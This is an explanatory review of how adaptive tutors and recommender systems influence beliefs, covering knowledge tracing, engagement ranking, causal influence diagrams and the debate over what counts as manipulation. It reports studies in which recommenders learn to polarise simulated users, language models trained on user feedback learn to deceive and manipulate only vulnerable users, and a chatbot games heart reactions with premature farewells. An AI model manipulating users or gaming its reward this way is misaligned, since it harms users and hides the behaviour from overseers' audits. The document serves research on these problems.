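# Manipulation and Belief Influence in Adaptive Tutoring and Recommender Systems

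## How tutors and recommenders decide what a person sees next

An adaptive tutor is teaching software that chooses each student's next exercise or lesson from an estimate of what the student currently knows, a method usually called adaptive sequencing. A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as posts, videos or products. The two have mostly separate histories. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began building tutors for programming and mathematics in the early 1980s. In *Modeling Student Knowledge*, Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000) counted about 150 schools in 14 American states using their algebra and geometry courses. Recommenders reached most people through online shops and, later, social media feeds.

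Adaptive tutors and recommender systems both change what people believe. An algebra tutor is meant to change what a student believes about equations, while a ranked news feed may change a reader's beliefs in ways that perhaps nobody planned. Belief influence is any change in a person's beliefs that the system's choices cause, good or bad, intended or not. Manipulation is the part of that influence that is wrongful or at least suspect, and people disagree about where it begins. Much of the disagreement depends on which number the system is trained to increase, so it helps to know how these systems pick the next item.

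### The loop both systems share

Tutoring and recommender systems choose each item using an estimate of something they can't observe directly, such as whether a student understands fractions or whether a user cares about football. A tutor estimates this from answers, typing and response times, while a feed uses taps, pauses and scrolling. The software then observes the person's response, updates its estimate, and chooses the next item.

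Mathematically, this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process. It is a decision process because each choice affects what comes next. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that bears on the future, and "partially observable" means that the chooser gets only clues to that state. *Towards Scalable Adaptive Learning with Graph Neural Networks and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) models tutoring this way, as a recommendation problem. The recommender is the agent, the population of students is its environment, the hidden state is what the learner knows, and each action is a document to study next. The model treats the effect of a given document on a given learner as unknown, which is a serious gap in practice. A game-playing program can learn from millions of simulated games, but nobody has a realistic simulator of a human student, as Singla,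 Rafferty and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Education*.

### A tutor's estimate, worked through

The classic way to estimate what a student knows is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which dates back to *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994). It breaks a subject into small rules, such as "to solve ax = b for x, divide both sides by a", and treats each rule as either learned or not learned. The tutor stores the probability that the student has learned each rule. The calculation uses four numbers: the chance that the student knew the rule beforehand, the chance of a slip (a wrong answer despite knowing the rule), the chance of a lucky guess, and the chance of learning the rule at each attempt. Designers fit these numbers in advance to the records of earlier students.

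Suppose the prior chance of mastery is 0.30, slip is 0.10, guess is 0.20 and the learning rate is 0.15. The student gets the first exercise right. Either she knew the rule and did not slip, which has probability 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, or she did not know it and guessed correctly, which has probability 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that she already knew the rule is now 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. The tutor then adds the chance that she did not know the rule but learned it while doing the exercise: 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.15 ≈ 0.71. The tutor uses 0.71 as the prior for the next exercise.

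| Correct answers so far | Estimate before the answer | After weighing the answer | After adding the chance of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The Pittsburgh tutors kept setting problems until the estimate for every rule in a section reached 0.95, so this student passes at her third correct answer. If she had got the third exercise wrong, the estimate would have dropped from 0.93 to about 0.68 and she would have kept practicing. Corbett and colleagues also showed students their estimates on the screen, as a row of bars that filled up and got a checkmark at mastery.

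The model is crude because it ignores forgetting and treats each rule as either fully learned or not learned at all. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, could not use it for a Python course that they later tested in a randomised trial in Taipei high schools. Beginners rarely get a program right on the first try, often because of a syntax error, so a tutor that records only "right" or "wrong" would never register mastery. Their replacement keeps the same loop but tracks a continuous level of mastery, using the student's starting level, the highest level she could reach, and how fast she improves. A language model supplies richer evidence by estimating how many serious attempts a problem took and judging the quality of the student's conversations with a chatbot.

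### The same loop in a feed

Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public description the company updated in June 2026, outlines a similar cycle. The software gathers posts from the accounts a user follows, and a lightweight model cuts them to roughly 700. Other models predict whether the user would like each post, skip it or send it to a friend, and how long she would look at it. The system then scores and sorts about 500 posts.

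How predictions turn into a single score is clearest at X, the social network, which put the code of its "For You" feed online in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. The documentation from X (2026) gives the formula: multiply the predicted probability of each action by a weight, and add up the results. Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. (An earlier formula, from the company's Twitter days, was the first that any major social media platform had published, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*.)

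In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.25. A provocative opinion has an 8% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a report, so it scores 0.08 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.48. It ranks higher, although fewer people would like it and twice as many would report it. Ranking purely by predicted clicks is the special case where only clicks have a non-zero weight. The system adds whatever the user does next to her history and uses that history for the next ranking.

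X's recommender, however, has no estimate like the tutor's 0.71 for a named rule. X has removed almost all hand-written rules, and its model works out relevance from the user's past likes, replies and shares. If a month of scrolling changed a user's mind about vaccines, the change might well show up in the model's predictions, but no labelled quantity would record it and no row of bars would show it to the user.

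### What counts as success

A system's reward is the number its training tries to raise. For a tutor, the reward is meant to measure a change in the person. Corbett and colleagues say they aim to change what the student knows more than to accommodate what the student prefers. Clement, Lopes and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, turned this aim into a formula for a program that taught seven- and eight-year-olds to handle money. The reward for an activity is the success rate over a child's recent answers minus the success rate over the answers just before them. If a child gets two of five right and then four of five, the reward is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Once she is getting everything right, the difference is zero, which favors moving on to another activity. The reward is also zero for an exercise that is far too hard for her.

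A recommender is typically rewarded when a user responds, for example by clicking. A click counts the same whether or not it changes the user, but changing her may make clicks easier to get. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some tastes are easier to satisfy than others: more content may exist for them, or a strong taste may produce more engagement than a weak one. Standard engagement measures don't score the change itself, so a system could overwrite a user's preferences entirely and still look successful, provided she stayed engaged.

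Tutors, like recommenders, have only people's responses to work with. In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) propose a reward that is zero for a wrong answer and, for a right one, increases with the difficulty of the exercise. This favours the hardest problem the student can still solve, but they acknowledge that it does not directly measure learning. Recommender designers also know that clicks are a poor guide to what people value. *MTRec* (2025) describes a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users whose ranking model learned from clicks alone, and notes that a click does not mean the user was satisfied after watching. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) mentions predictions based on user surveys as well as behaviour. The difference is that a tutor uses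 a right answer as evidence of what the student knows, while a feed that ranks by clicks treats the click itself as the goal.

### Beliefs, preferences, skills and behaviour

"A change in the person" can be a change in her beliefs (what she holds true), preferences (what she likes or wants), skills (what she can do) or behaviour (what she does). A student may believe that dividing both sides of an equation by the same number keeps them equal, prefer football to algebra, be able to solve 2x = 12, and close the laptop, but only closing the laptop appears directly in a log.

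The categories of belief and skill overlap. The psychological theory behind the Pittsburgh tutors separates declarative knowledge, which is factual, from procedural knowledge, which consists of if–then rules for acting. In this theory, a student first stores the textbook sentence about dividing both sides as a fact, and practice then produces a rule she can apply. She gets both the belief that the method works and the skill of using it from the same exercises, and the tutor's single probability does not separate them. It is therefore fair to say that a mathematics tutor influences beliefs, even if its designers would more naturally talk about skills.

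Preferences depend on beliefs in a similar way. Someone may prefer one newspaper because she thinks it is accurate, and would drop it if she stopped thinking so. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, warn that the boundary between a person's preferences and beliefs is hard to draw, and that a trained system may not represent them separately. This matters because much of the technical work on recommenders models preferences. We can probably learn something about beliefs from its results, but that inference needs an argument.

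### Planning over many steps

Most recommenders have traditionally been greedy, meaning they show whatever has the highest predicted response right now. Reinforcement learning looks further ahead by training a system, through trial and error, to make the choices that bring the most reward over time. The system learns a policy, which is a rule that picks the next action from what the system has observed so far. Training judges a policy by its expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Only the next response counts when γ is 0, and responses far in the future count almost as much when γ is near 1. Singla and colleagues attribute the power of this approach to the fact that an action affects both the immediate reward and the next state, and through that state every later reward.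 In a tutor or a feed, the state is largely that of the person using it.

In a toy example, a user clicks on cooking videos half the time, and showing her more of them doesn't change that. She clicks on videos about a political scandal only 40% of the time, but showing her one raises the chance for later ones to 70%. A greedy system picks cooking, since 0.5 is higher than 0.4. Over three steps without discounting, though, cooking brings 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 expected clicks, and scandal brings 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.8. Scandal scores higher because it changes her, even though nobody programmed the system to change users. The same figures could be a student's chances of answering correctly, with easy revision in place of cooking and a hard new topic in place of the scandal. A system that plans ahead would then pick the hard topic, as a good teacher would. The arithmetic is the same in both cases,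 so it can't explain why one is worrying and the other admirable.

Some tutoring systems plan ahead when choosing what to show a student next. *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (2016) found that this kind of planning could speed up learning relative to baseline in two concept-learning tasks. Chung and colleagues built a system that simulates many possible exercise sequences, finds the one with the best predicted performance, and sets only its first exercise. The system plans again after the student responds.

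Large recommenders have been slower to adopt reinforcement learning. In *RecoMind* (2025), Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues at Pinterest wrote that it was still rarely used at web scale, because there are hundreds of millions of items to try out and existing software is hard to convert. They trained a policy on simulated users, to avoid exposing real users to its early mistakes, and then tested it on a live video platform. The number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81%. The effects on whether people come back are much smaller. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a 0.021% gain in weekly retention on the short-video feed of Kuaishou, a Chinese platform, though Kuaishou is large enough that this is still many people.

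Designers can also give a recommender a long horizon without reinforcement learning. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) searched Pinterest's records for behaviour within a single visit that predicts whether a user becomes more active in the following weeks. Saving images and following long chains of related images predicted this, but skimming many topics did not once they accounted for how much each user had seen. They then added such signals to the rewards of ordinary ranking models across the home feed, search and notifications. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, Instagram's suggested posts depend partly on a similar forecast of how long a user will keep watching short videos after opening one. Even greedy recommenders, which have a short horizon, shifted users' preferences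 in simulations by Carroll and colleagues (2022), though less than recommenders that planned ahead.

### What is in dispute

Can software that chooses what people see avoid influencing what they believe? If not, which influence should count as manipulation? Would a tutor or feed still work if it were barred from steering beliefs?

One view is that a system should have no incentive to steer people's beliefs at all. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops this approach for news readers' preferences, treating them as a "delicate state" that a system pursuing clicks should not try to change. A second view is that influence is unavoidable and only some of it is manipulation. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2023 that a program that orders mathematics exercises would be useless if it did not try to change what students believe. A third view is that influence is manipulation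 when it is covert and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making.

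## The view that systems should not steer beliefs at all

A company that wanted its news feed to change readers' opinions for the better would have to decide how much to reward the feed when a reader becomes more favorable to nuclear power or less favorable to immigration. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* calls this sort of job an "unenviable task" and recommends avoiding it by designing the system so that it gains nothing from changing people's opinions in any direction.

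There may be no correct ranking of political opinions. If there is one, it might still be wrong to build it into software, and we might not trust a company's engineers to find it. The paper calls something "delicate" only if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political opinions seem to meet both conditions. A system that pushes hard on them with a slightly wrong reward could do a lot of damage.

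Penalising the feed whenever a reader changes her mind would reward it for keeping good arguments away from her. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between having no incentive to change someone's preferences and having an incentive to preserve them. They usually favour having no incentive, because people should remain free to change in response to arguments and evidence. Asking users whether they approve of the system doesn't solve the problem either, because a system can win approval by making people easier to please. Removing the incentive to change preferences is also practical, because designers don't have to foresee every trick a system might learn.

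Even this strict view concerns a system's incentives to change beliefs, so it allows some influence. A feed with no incentive to change opinions will still change some by accident. The view therefore also assumes that accidental influence is mostly harmless. *Path-Specific Objectives* compares this to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. It suggests that political beliefs may be like this, because most people can think critically and hear from many sides. That is only a hypothesis, and it's probably the weakest step in the argument.

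### Finding the incentive on a diagram

Designers can only remove an incentive if they know where it is. The usual tool for finding it is a causal influence diagram, a graph of how a system's decisions affect the world and, through it, the system's reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) worked out the theory in *Agent Incentives*. A diagram has decision nodes for what the system chooses, utility nodes for its reward, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow into a decision node shows what the system knows when it chooses, and any other arrow means that the first node directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop.

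One of their examples is a content recommender that chooses which posts to show and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because people can only click on what they see. They also affect clicks indirectly, by influencing the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks on. People worry about this indirect route.

A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when changing that variable is a means to more reward. The test is to keep an optimal policy's choices fixed but give the variable the value it would have had under some different choice. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, this changes the expected reward given what the system has observed. In symbols, the condition is E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U], where U is the total reward, X is the variable, and X_d is the value X would take if the system had chosen d.

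For example, three scandal videos brought 1.8 expected clicks from the toy user in the previous section, because the first one raised her chance of clicking on each of the others from 40% to 70%. If she had seen the same three videos but her interest in scandal had stayed where cooking videos would have left it, the total would have been 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2. The other 0.6 clicks came entirely from the change in her interest, so the system has an instrumental control incentive over it.

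Identifying a possible instrumental control incentive often requires no numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows one over a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The user's influenced opinions lie on such a path. Her original opinions don't. The recommender might do better if it could set them, but it can't change what she thought before it showed her anything. Clicks also lie on such a path, but that is acceptable because the recommender is supposed to seek them. An instrumental control incentive is therefore a fault only if the variable is something the system should leave alone.

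A path shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and the method requires whoever draws the causal arrows to know them already. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues add that a system may never act on an incentive it has, for instance because it had too little data or training. The path also exists for any tutor whose reward depends on right answers, because exercises affect the student's beliefs, which affect her score. Critics of the strict view use mathematics exercises as an example.

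### Greedy systems can acquire the incentive too

One might expect this problem to affect only systems that plan ahead. A greedy recommender optimizes only for the next click, so a change in the user that leads to more clicks next week should not count toward its objective. That would be reassuring, since most recommenders have been greedy.

Krueger and colleagues found that keeping a system short-sighted is harder than it looks. They use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in the data a system receives that is caused by the system's own behaviour. Snowy roads change the data of a crash predictor trained in summer, but this is not an auto-induced shift because the predictor did not cause the snow. A recommender can cause its own shift by driving away moderate readers or by changing what its remaining readers want. Either way, its predictions may become more accurate without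 the recommender getting any better at the job its designers had in mind.

They first tested this in a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next turn. A program trained only on its immediate reward should defect every time, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

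Then they added population-based training. This method trains many copies of a program side by side, and at regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Large populations trained this way often learned to cooperate. No individual program was looking ahead, but programs that had happened to cooperate earlier were now scoring well, and so they got copied. The selection did the planning. (Another common learning method went wrong without any copying, in 10 of 30 runs, although only from a specially chosen starting point.)

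Their simulated news recommender has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives and the recommender picks an article for the top position. If her type likes the article, users of that type visit more often. Her type also becomes slightly more interested in the article's topic, whatever it is. The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time to predict the next click. In some runs, they also copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps.

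Copying made the recommenders more accurate, and they improved sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and increased the overall change in interests. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically collapsed into a single type of user. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate; below that level, copying was associated with less shift than ordinary training.

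This simulation does not show how much real feeds change their readers. Krueger and colleagues say that the shift happens "by construction" and that the simulation is an extremely crude picture of reality. They show that, if recommendations do change people, selecting the best-scoring recommenders can make the change larger. *Path-Specific Objectives* later reran the simulation with a recommender that chose articles at random, and interests still drifted, so the incentive added to a drift that was already there.

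Companies also retrain models, tune their settings and keep the versions that do well. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this selection could push recommenders towards long-term manipulative strategies even if each model only optimises a short-term measure. This is a conjecture about commercial practice, but it seems reasonable.

### A recommender that learned to polarise its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first version 2021) gives the best-known demonstration of the worry. The paper uses "user tampering" to mean a recommender changing users' opinions because that raises later engagement. It distinguishes between tampering that is learnable, which requires a path in the causal influence diagram from a recommendation, through the user's opinions, to later reward, and tampering that a system exploits, which requires that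 its learned policy use that path.

They explain the need for a separate "opinions" node with a story about two students. Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The recommender's records of them are identical. If the recommender now shows both students an article about federal politics, Alice is more likely to click, and only something missing from the records can explain why.

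In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing post. It earns one point per click. The five users start with different probabilities of clicking on each kind of post.

| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
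| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Under another important rule, seeing a right-wing post makes a left-wing user more likely to click on left-wing posts afterwards, and the reverse is true for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research finding that heavy exposure to the other side's content can often make people more partisan. The rule multiplies the click probability by a "polarisation factor". In their appendix, they require only that this factor average more than 1. In the runs they reported, it varied at random between 1.01 and 1.10, with an average of 1.055, and click probabilities were capped at 0.75.

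They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error the total reward each action will eventually bring. They used the simplest version because it provably approaches the best policy. A more elaborate version might have settled on a harmless policy with high reward and missed a harmful one with higher reward.

The trained recommender showed a left-wing user left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the sequence, which revealed what she would click on. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, even though she rarely clicked on them. It showed left-wing posts for the remaining half. For right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with the political sides reversed. The same three phases appeared with four users who were not part of its training, and retraining from scratch repeatedly produced the same strategy.

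The centrist user was the exception and got recommendations in line with her initial tastes. This is expected, because the polarisation rule doesn't apply to centrists. Her case still works as a rough control, since the recommender used the polarising phase only on people it could polarise.

The strategy can increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user 30 left-wing posts would bring 30 × 0.40 = 12 expected clicks. Showing her eight right-wing posts first would bring only 0.8 clicks, but it would raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 0.40 to about 0.40 × 1.055⁸ ≈ 0.61. The remaining 22 posts would then bring about 13.5 clicks, for a total of 14.3. This assumes that the recommender has identified her as strong-left from the start. If identifying her takes a quarter of the sequence, the total falls back to about 12.

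This may help to explain why a simple comparison policy that Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote earned rewards similar to the recommender's. The policy recommends at random for the first ten posts, then always picks whichever source has done best so far. It doesn't use the polarising strategy, though it shows a few polarising posts by chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans take the result as a further reason to worry, since the recommender kept learning to polarise people even though a harmless policy would have done about as well. But the result could also be read more hopefully, since it suggests that a company could stop polarising people and lose little, at least in this simulation.

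No real users took part, and the simulation probably makes tampering easier than it would be in life. The effect of each post is permanent, nothing else influences the user, and she never gets annoyed and leaves. Most importantly, the researchers built the polarisation rule into the simulation. The recommender learned to use the rule, which is a real finding, but the experiment cannot show whether people work that way. The simulated posts also change only the user's probability of clicking. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, but a reader can click on more left-wing posts without believing anything new.

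They nonetheless conclude that tampering is almost unavoidably learnable for a commercial feed built entirely with reinforcement learning. Such a feed is rewarded at least partly for what users do, and it needs a record of their responses to plan ahead. Because those responses depend on users' opinions, and posts can change opinions, the feed can learn to increase its reward by showing posts that change them. They doubt that companies will stop rewarding engagement, and a company that gave up planning ahead would have no reason to use reinforcement learning.

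The logic seems sound, but the conclusion covers only what a system could learn to do. Whether a real feed exploits the path depends on how much posts influence people, which can't be read off a diagram. Sparr (2022) is similarly careful in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*. In this master's thesis, Sparr gave simulated recommenders rewards that encouraged manipulation, to show that somebody might one day do so deliberately. Sparr did not set out to prove that this was already happening, or even that the technology of the time allowed it.

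### Language models trained on users' reactions

More recent evidence comes from chatbots, which some companies now train on the same kinds of signals as feeds. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

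This resembles the profiling phase in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, and it would make a real system hard to inspect, because a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two with vulnerable users and the other 98 would look fine. However, the users were again simulated, so the experiment shows what models learn when some people are easy to manipulate, but not how many real people are.

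Meta has run an experiment of this kind on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the company's chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They then randomly assigned users to different versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the ordinary chatbot, a rise from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies.

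The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and it began to say goodbye too often. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said farewell to people who had not finished talking. Its helpfulness score also fell by 16%. A milder version received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness fell by 4%.

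A system in public use did learn to exploit the metric it was meant to raise. But Han and colleagues measured reactions, and a stray "bye" is very different from changing what somebody believes. The set-up could hardly have produced the long-term strategies that worry Kasirzadeh and Evans, because the reward scored each reply separately, and a reply earned nothing extra for changing the user in a way that would raise later scores. That could change, because Han and colleagues name retention and trust among the things they would like to optimise next, and both would lie downstream of the user's opinions on a causal influence diagram.

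### Does anyone hold the view in full?

In 2023 Carroll and colleagues cited the papers by Krueger and by Kasirzadeh and Evans as examples of a conservative approach that classes all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. Krueger co-wrote that critique, so it partly criticizes Krueger's own earlier work.

As a description of the 2020 paper it seems too strong. Krueger and colleagues do regard it as a form of cheating, in many cases, when a news recommender changes its readers to make them more predictable. But they also write that such shifts are neither good nor bad in themselves and are often desirable. Their example is a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake, the collisions don't happen, and the system has changed its own data for the better. What matters to them is whether the shift serves the goal the designers had in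 mind. An algebra tutor passes that test easily. (So, unfortunately, would a feed whose owners wanted to radicalise people, which suggests that the designers' goal can't be the whole standard.)

The description fits Kasirzadeh and Evans better. Their definition of tampering doesn't mention harm. In one of their hypothetical cases, a feed gets someone interested in basketball so that she will later respond to a drink advertisement featuring the sport. This counts as tampering by their definition, even though taking up basketball hardly harms her. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues equate not manipulating a user's opinions with having no instrumental control incentive over them. Both groups are writing about feeds when they discuss opinions, though, and it isn't clear that they would say the same of a tutor.

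*Path-Specific Objectives* gives a reason to treat tutors differently. Its case for removing incentives applies to things that are hard to write a reward for. A reward for solving 2x = 12 is easy to write because there is a right answer. It is harder to write one for what a history course leads students to think about a disputed war, or for whether a struggling student comes to believe that she is bad at mathematics.

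## The view that influence is unavoidable and only some of it is manipulation

A program that looks for the best order of algebra exercises is trying to change what students believe. If all intentional influence is manipulation, the program manipulates every student who uses it. Carroll and colleagues raised this case in 2023 against the strict view. Laid out in steps, their argument runs:

1. Almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them.
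2. Many systems are valuable because of that influence.
3. A system that learns how to order maths exercises has, by design, an incentive to change students' beliefs, and it would be effectively useless if it did not act on that incentive.
4. People can meaningfully consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics.
5. So a definition of manipulation that covers all intended influence is too wide.

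The first two steps are empirical, although the second also depends on what people value. The third is only partly empirical. The tutor's incentive follows from its design, since it is rewarded for right answers. Whether the tutor would be useless without that incentive is an empirical question, and the claim is open to doubt because people learn from printed textbooks, which have no incentives. The fourth step is conceptual because it concerns what consent can cover, not whether any particular student has given it. The conclusion also needs the unstated premise that "manipulation" should refer to something suspect. Someone who used the word neutrally could accept the first four steps and still say that the tutor manipulates its students and that this is good.

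The first step supports the argument less than it seems to. A teacher can't avoid influencing her pupils' politics a little, through her tone of voice or choice of examples, but that doesn't mean she may try to change how they will vote. Defenders of the strict view already accept that some influence is unavoidable, and object only to systems that gain from it. The argument therefore rests mainly on the maths exercises. One good counterexample is enough to refute a definition of manipulation that covers all intended influence, but it shows only that some intended influence is acceptable. A feed that aims to change readers' minds about immigration might still be manipulative.

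### Four features of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that others use to define manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't offer their own definition.

Designers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, but they need to examine the training data as well as the reward. A language model trained to imitate internet text may learn manipulative behavior that no reward was meant to encourage. The system's power also matters, because a system that barely affects people has little incentive to try to change them. Incentive is a poor test by itself, since a system may never act on its incentives, and a program with random initial settings could by chance behave very manipulatively without having any.

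Intent is meant to pick out the systems that reliably act on their incentives. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that this doesn't imply anything about whether the system has a mind, and that its designers remain responsible for it. One test for intent is to change the consequences of an action and see whether the system adapts. For example, if a recommender shows scandal videos because they raise a user's later clicks, it should learn to stop when they no longer do. But researchers disagree about how much planning is enough, and the more precise definitions require access to a system's predictions about the world, which it may not store in a readable form. Leaving intent out of the definition is also a problem, because a system that tries actions at random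 while learning might covertly harm someone just once, and it seems odd to call that manipulation.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. In the 2023 paper, covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, where she knows and agrees, and from coercion, where she knows and doesn't agree. Researchers could ask users what they have noticed, but people tend to say yes to leading questions, and even designers don't fully understand some of these systems. It is also unclear whether what must be hidden is the fact that software is choosing, how it chooses, or how it was trained. Few students could explain how a tutor estimates their mastery of a rule, but that hardly makes the tutor manipulative. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, drop the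 covertness requirement because they think people can be manipulated while knowing exactly how the manipulation works.

On one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. It doesn't specify what "better off" means, which is especially contentious for political beliefs. An action can also be manipulative without being harmful. Making registration the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't bother to change the default. Some would call this method manipulative even though many would call the result good.

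The table below applies the four features to three imaginary systems. The maths tutor plans ahead and is rewarded for right answers. The news recommender picks the article from one newspaper that a reader is most likely to open next. The political feed uses reinforcement learning to maximize clicks and replies over several months. The entries are judgments based on these designs, not measurements.

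| | Maths tutor | News recommender | Engagement-ranked political feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to change beliefs | Strong, and put there on purpose | Weak, because only the next click counts | Strong, as a by-product of seeking engagement |
| Intent | High, because it plans how exercises will change the student | Low | Possible, but someone would have to test for it |
| Covertness | Low about its purpose, higher about its method | Moderate | High, because users see posts and not the aim behind their order |
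| Harm | Usually low, though it could discourage a weak student | Usually low, and disputed if it narrows what people read | Disputed, and possibly serious |

The tutor scores at least as high as the political feed on incentive and intent. A rule based on those two features alone would classify the tutor as manipulative and the news recommender as not manipulative, and would not reliably distinguish the tutor from the feed. Covertness and harm distinguish the two. Some theories of manipulation treat hidden influence as central. Judging harm requires a way to tell good changes in a person from bad ones, and researchers have mainly suggested comparing her with how she would have been without the system, or asking her.

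### Comparing people with how they would have been

The crudest baseline is the person's starting point. It counts any change against the system, so a newspaper would be faulted for informing its readers. Carroll and colleagues proposed a more forgiving baseline in their 2022 paper on preference shifts. They list some changes that they are fairly confident are harmless, which they call "safe shifts", and flag a recommender for investigation if it shifts people's preferences in ways far from these.

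Their main candidate for a safe shift is how someone's preferences would change if a recommender picked items at random. Ideally they would use how preferences would change for a person who could see all the available content and fully control how her tastes developed. No such person exists, but random selection at least removes the influence of the recommender's objective.

The distance from a safe shift is the difference between how much a user values the items she chose and how much she would have valued them under the safe preferences. It is calculated as D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ], where xₜ is the item she chose at step t, uₜ is her preferences at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences she would have had. For example, if a scandal video is worth 0.9 to her today but would have been worth only 0.2 after a month of random recommendations, it adds 0.7 to the distance.

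The researchers tested the idea in a simulation where a user's preferences are represented as a direction on a circle. All users start near 130°. At each step, a user sees a list of items and tends to pick one that suits her. Her preferences then move towards ones she expects the recommender to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic model. The researchers made users more predictable near 80° and especially near 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' preferences towards those directions.

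They trained greedy recommenders and recommenders that plan ahead, each with and without a penalty for preference shifts outside those defined as safe. The penalised versions gave equal weight to the value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had with random recommendations. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated users.

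| Value of chosen items, judged by | Greedy | Planning ahead | Greedy, penalised | Planning ahead, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but by recommending items that users would originally have found worthless. The penalty largely fixed this but lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it is about 30%, which would probably matter to a company that sells advertising.

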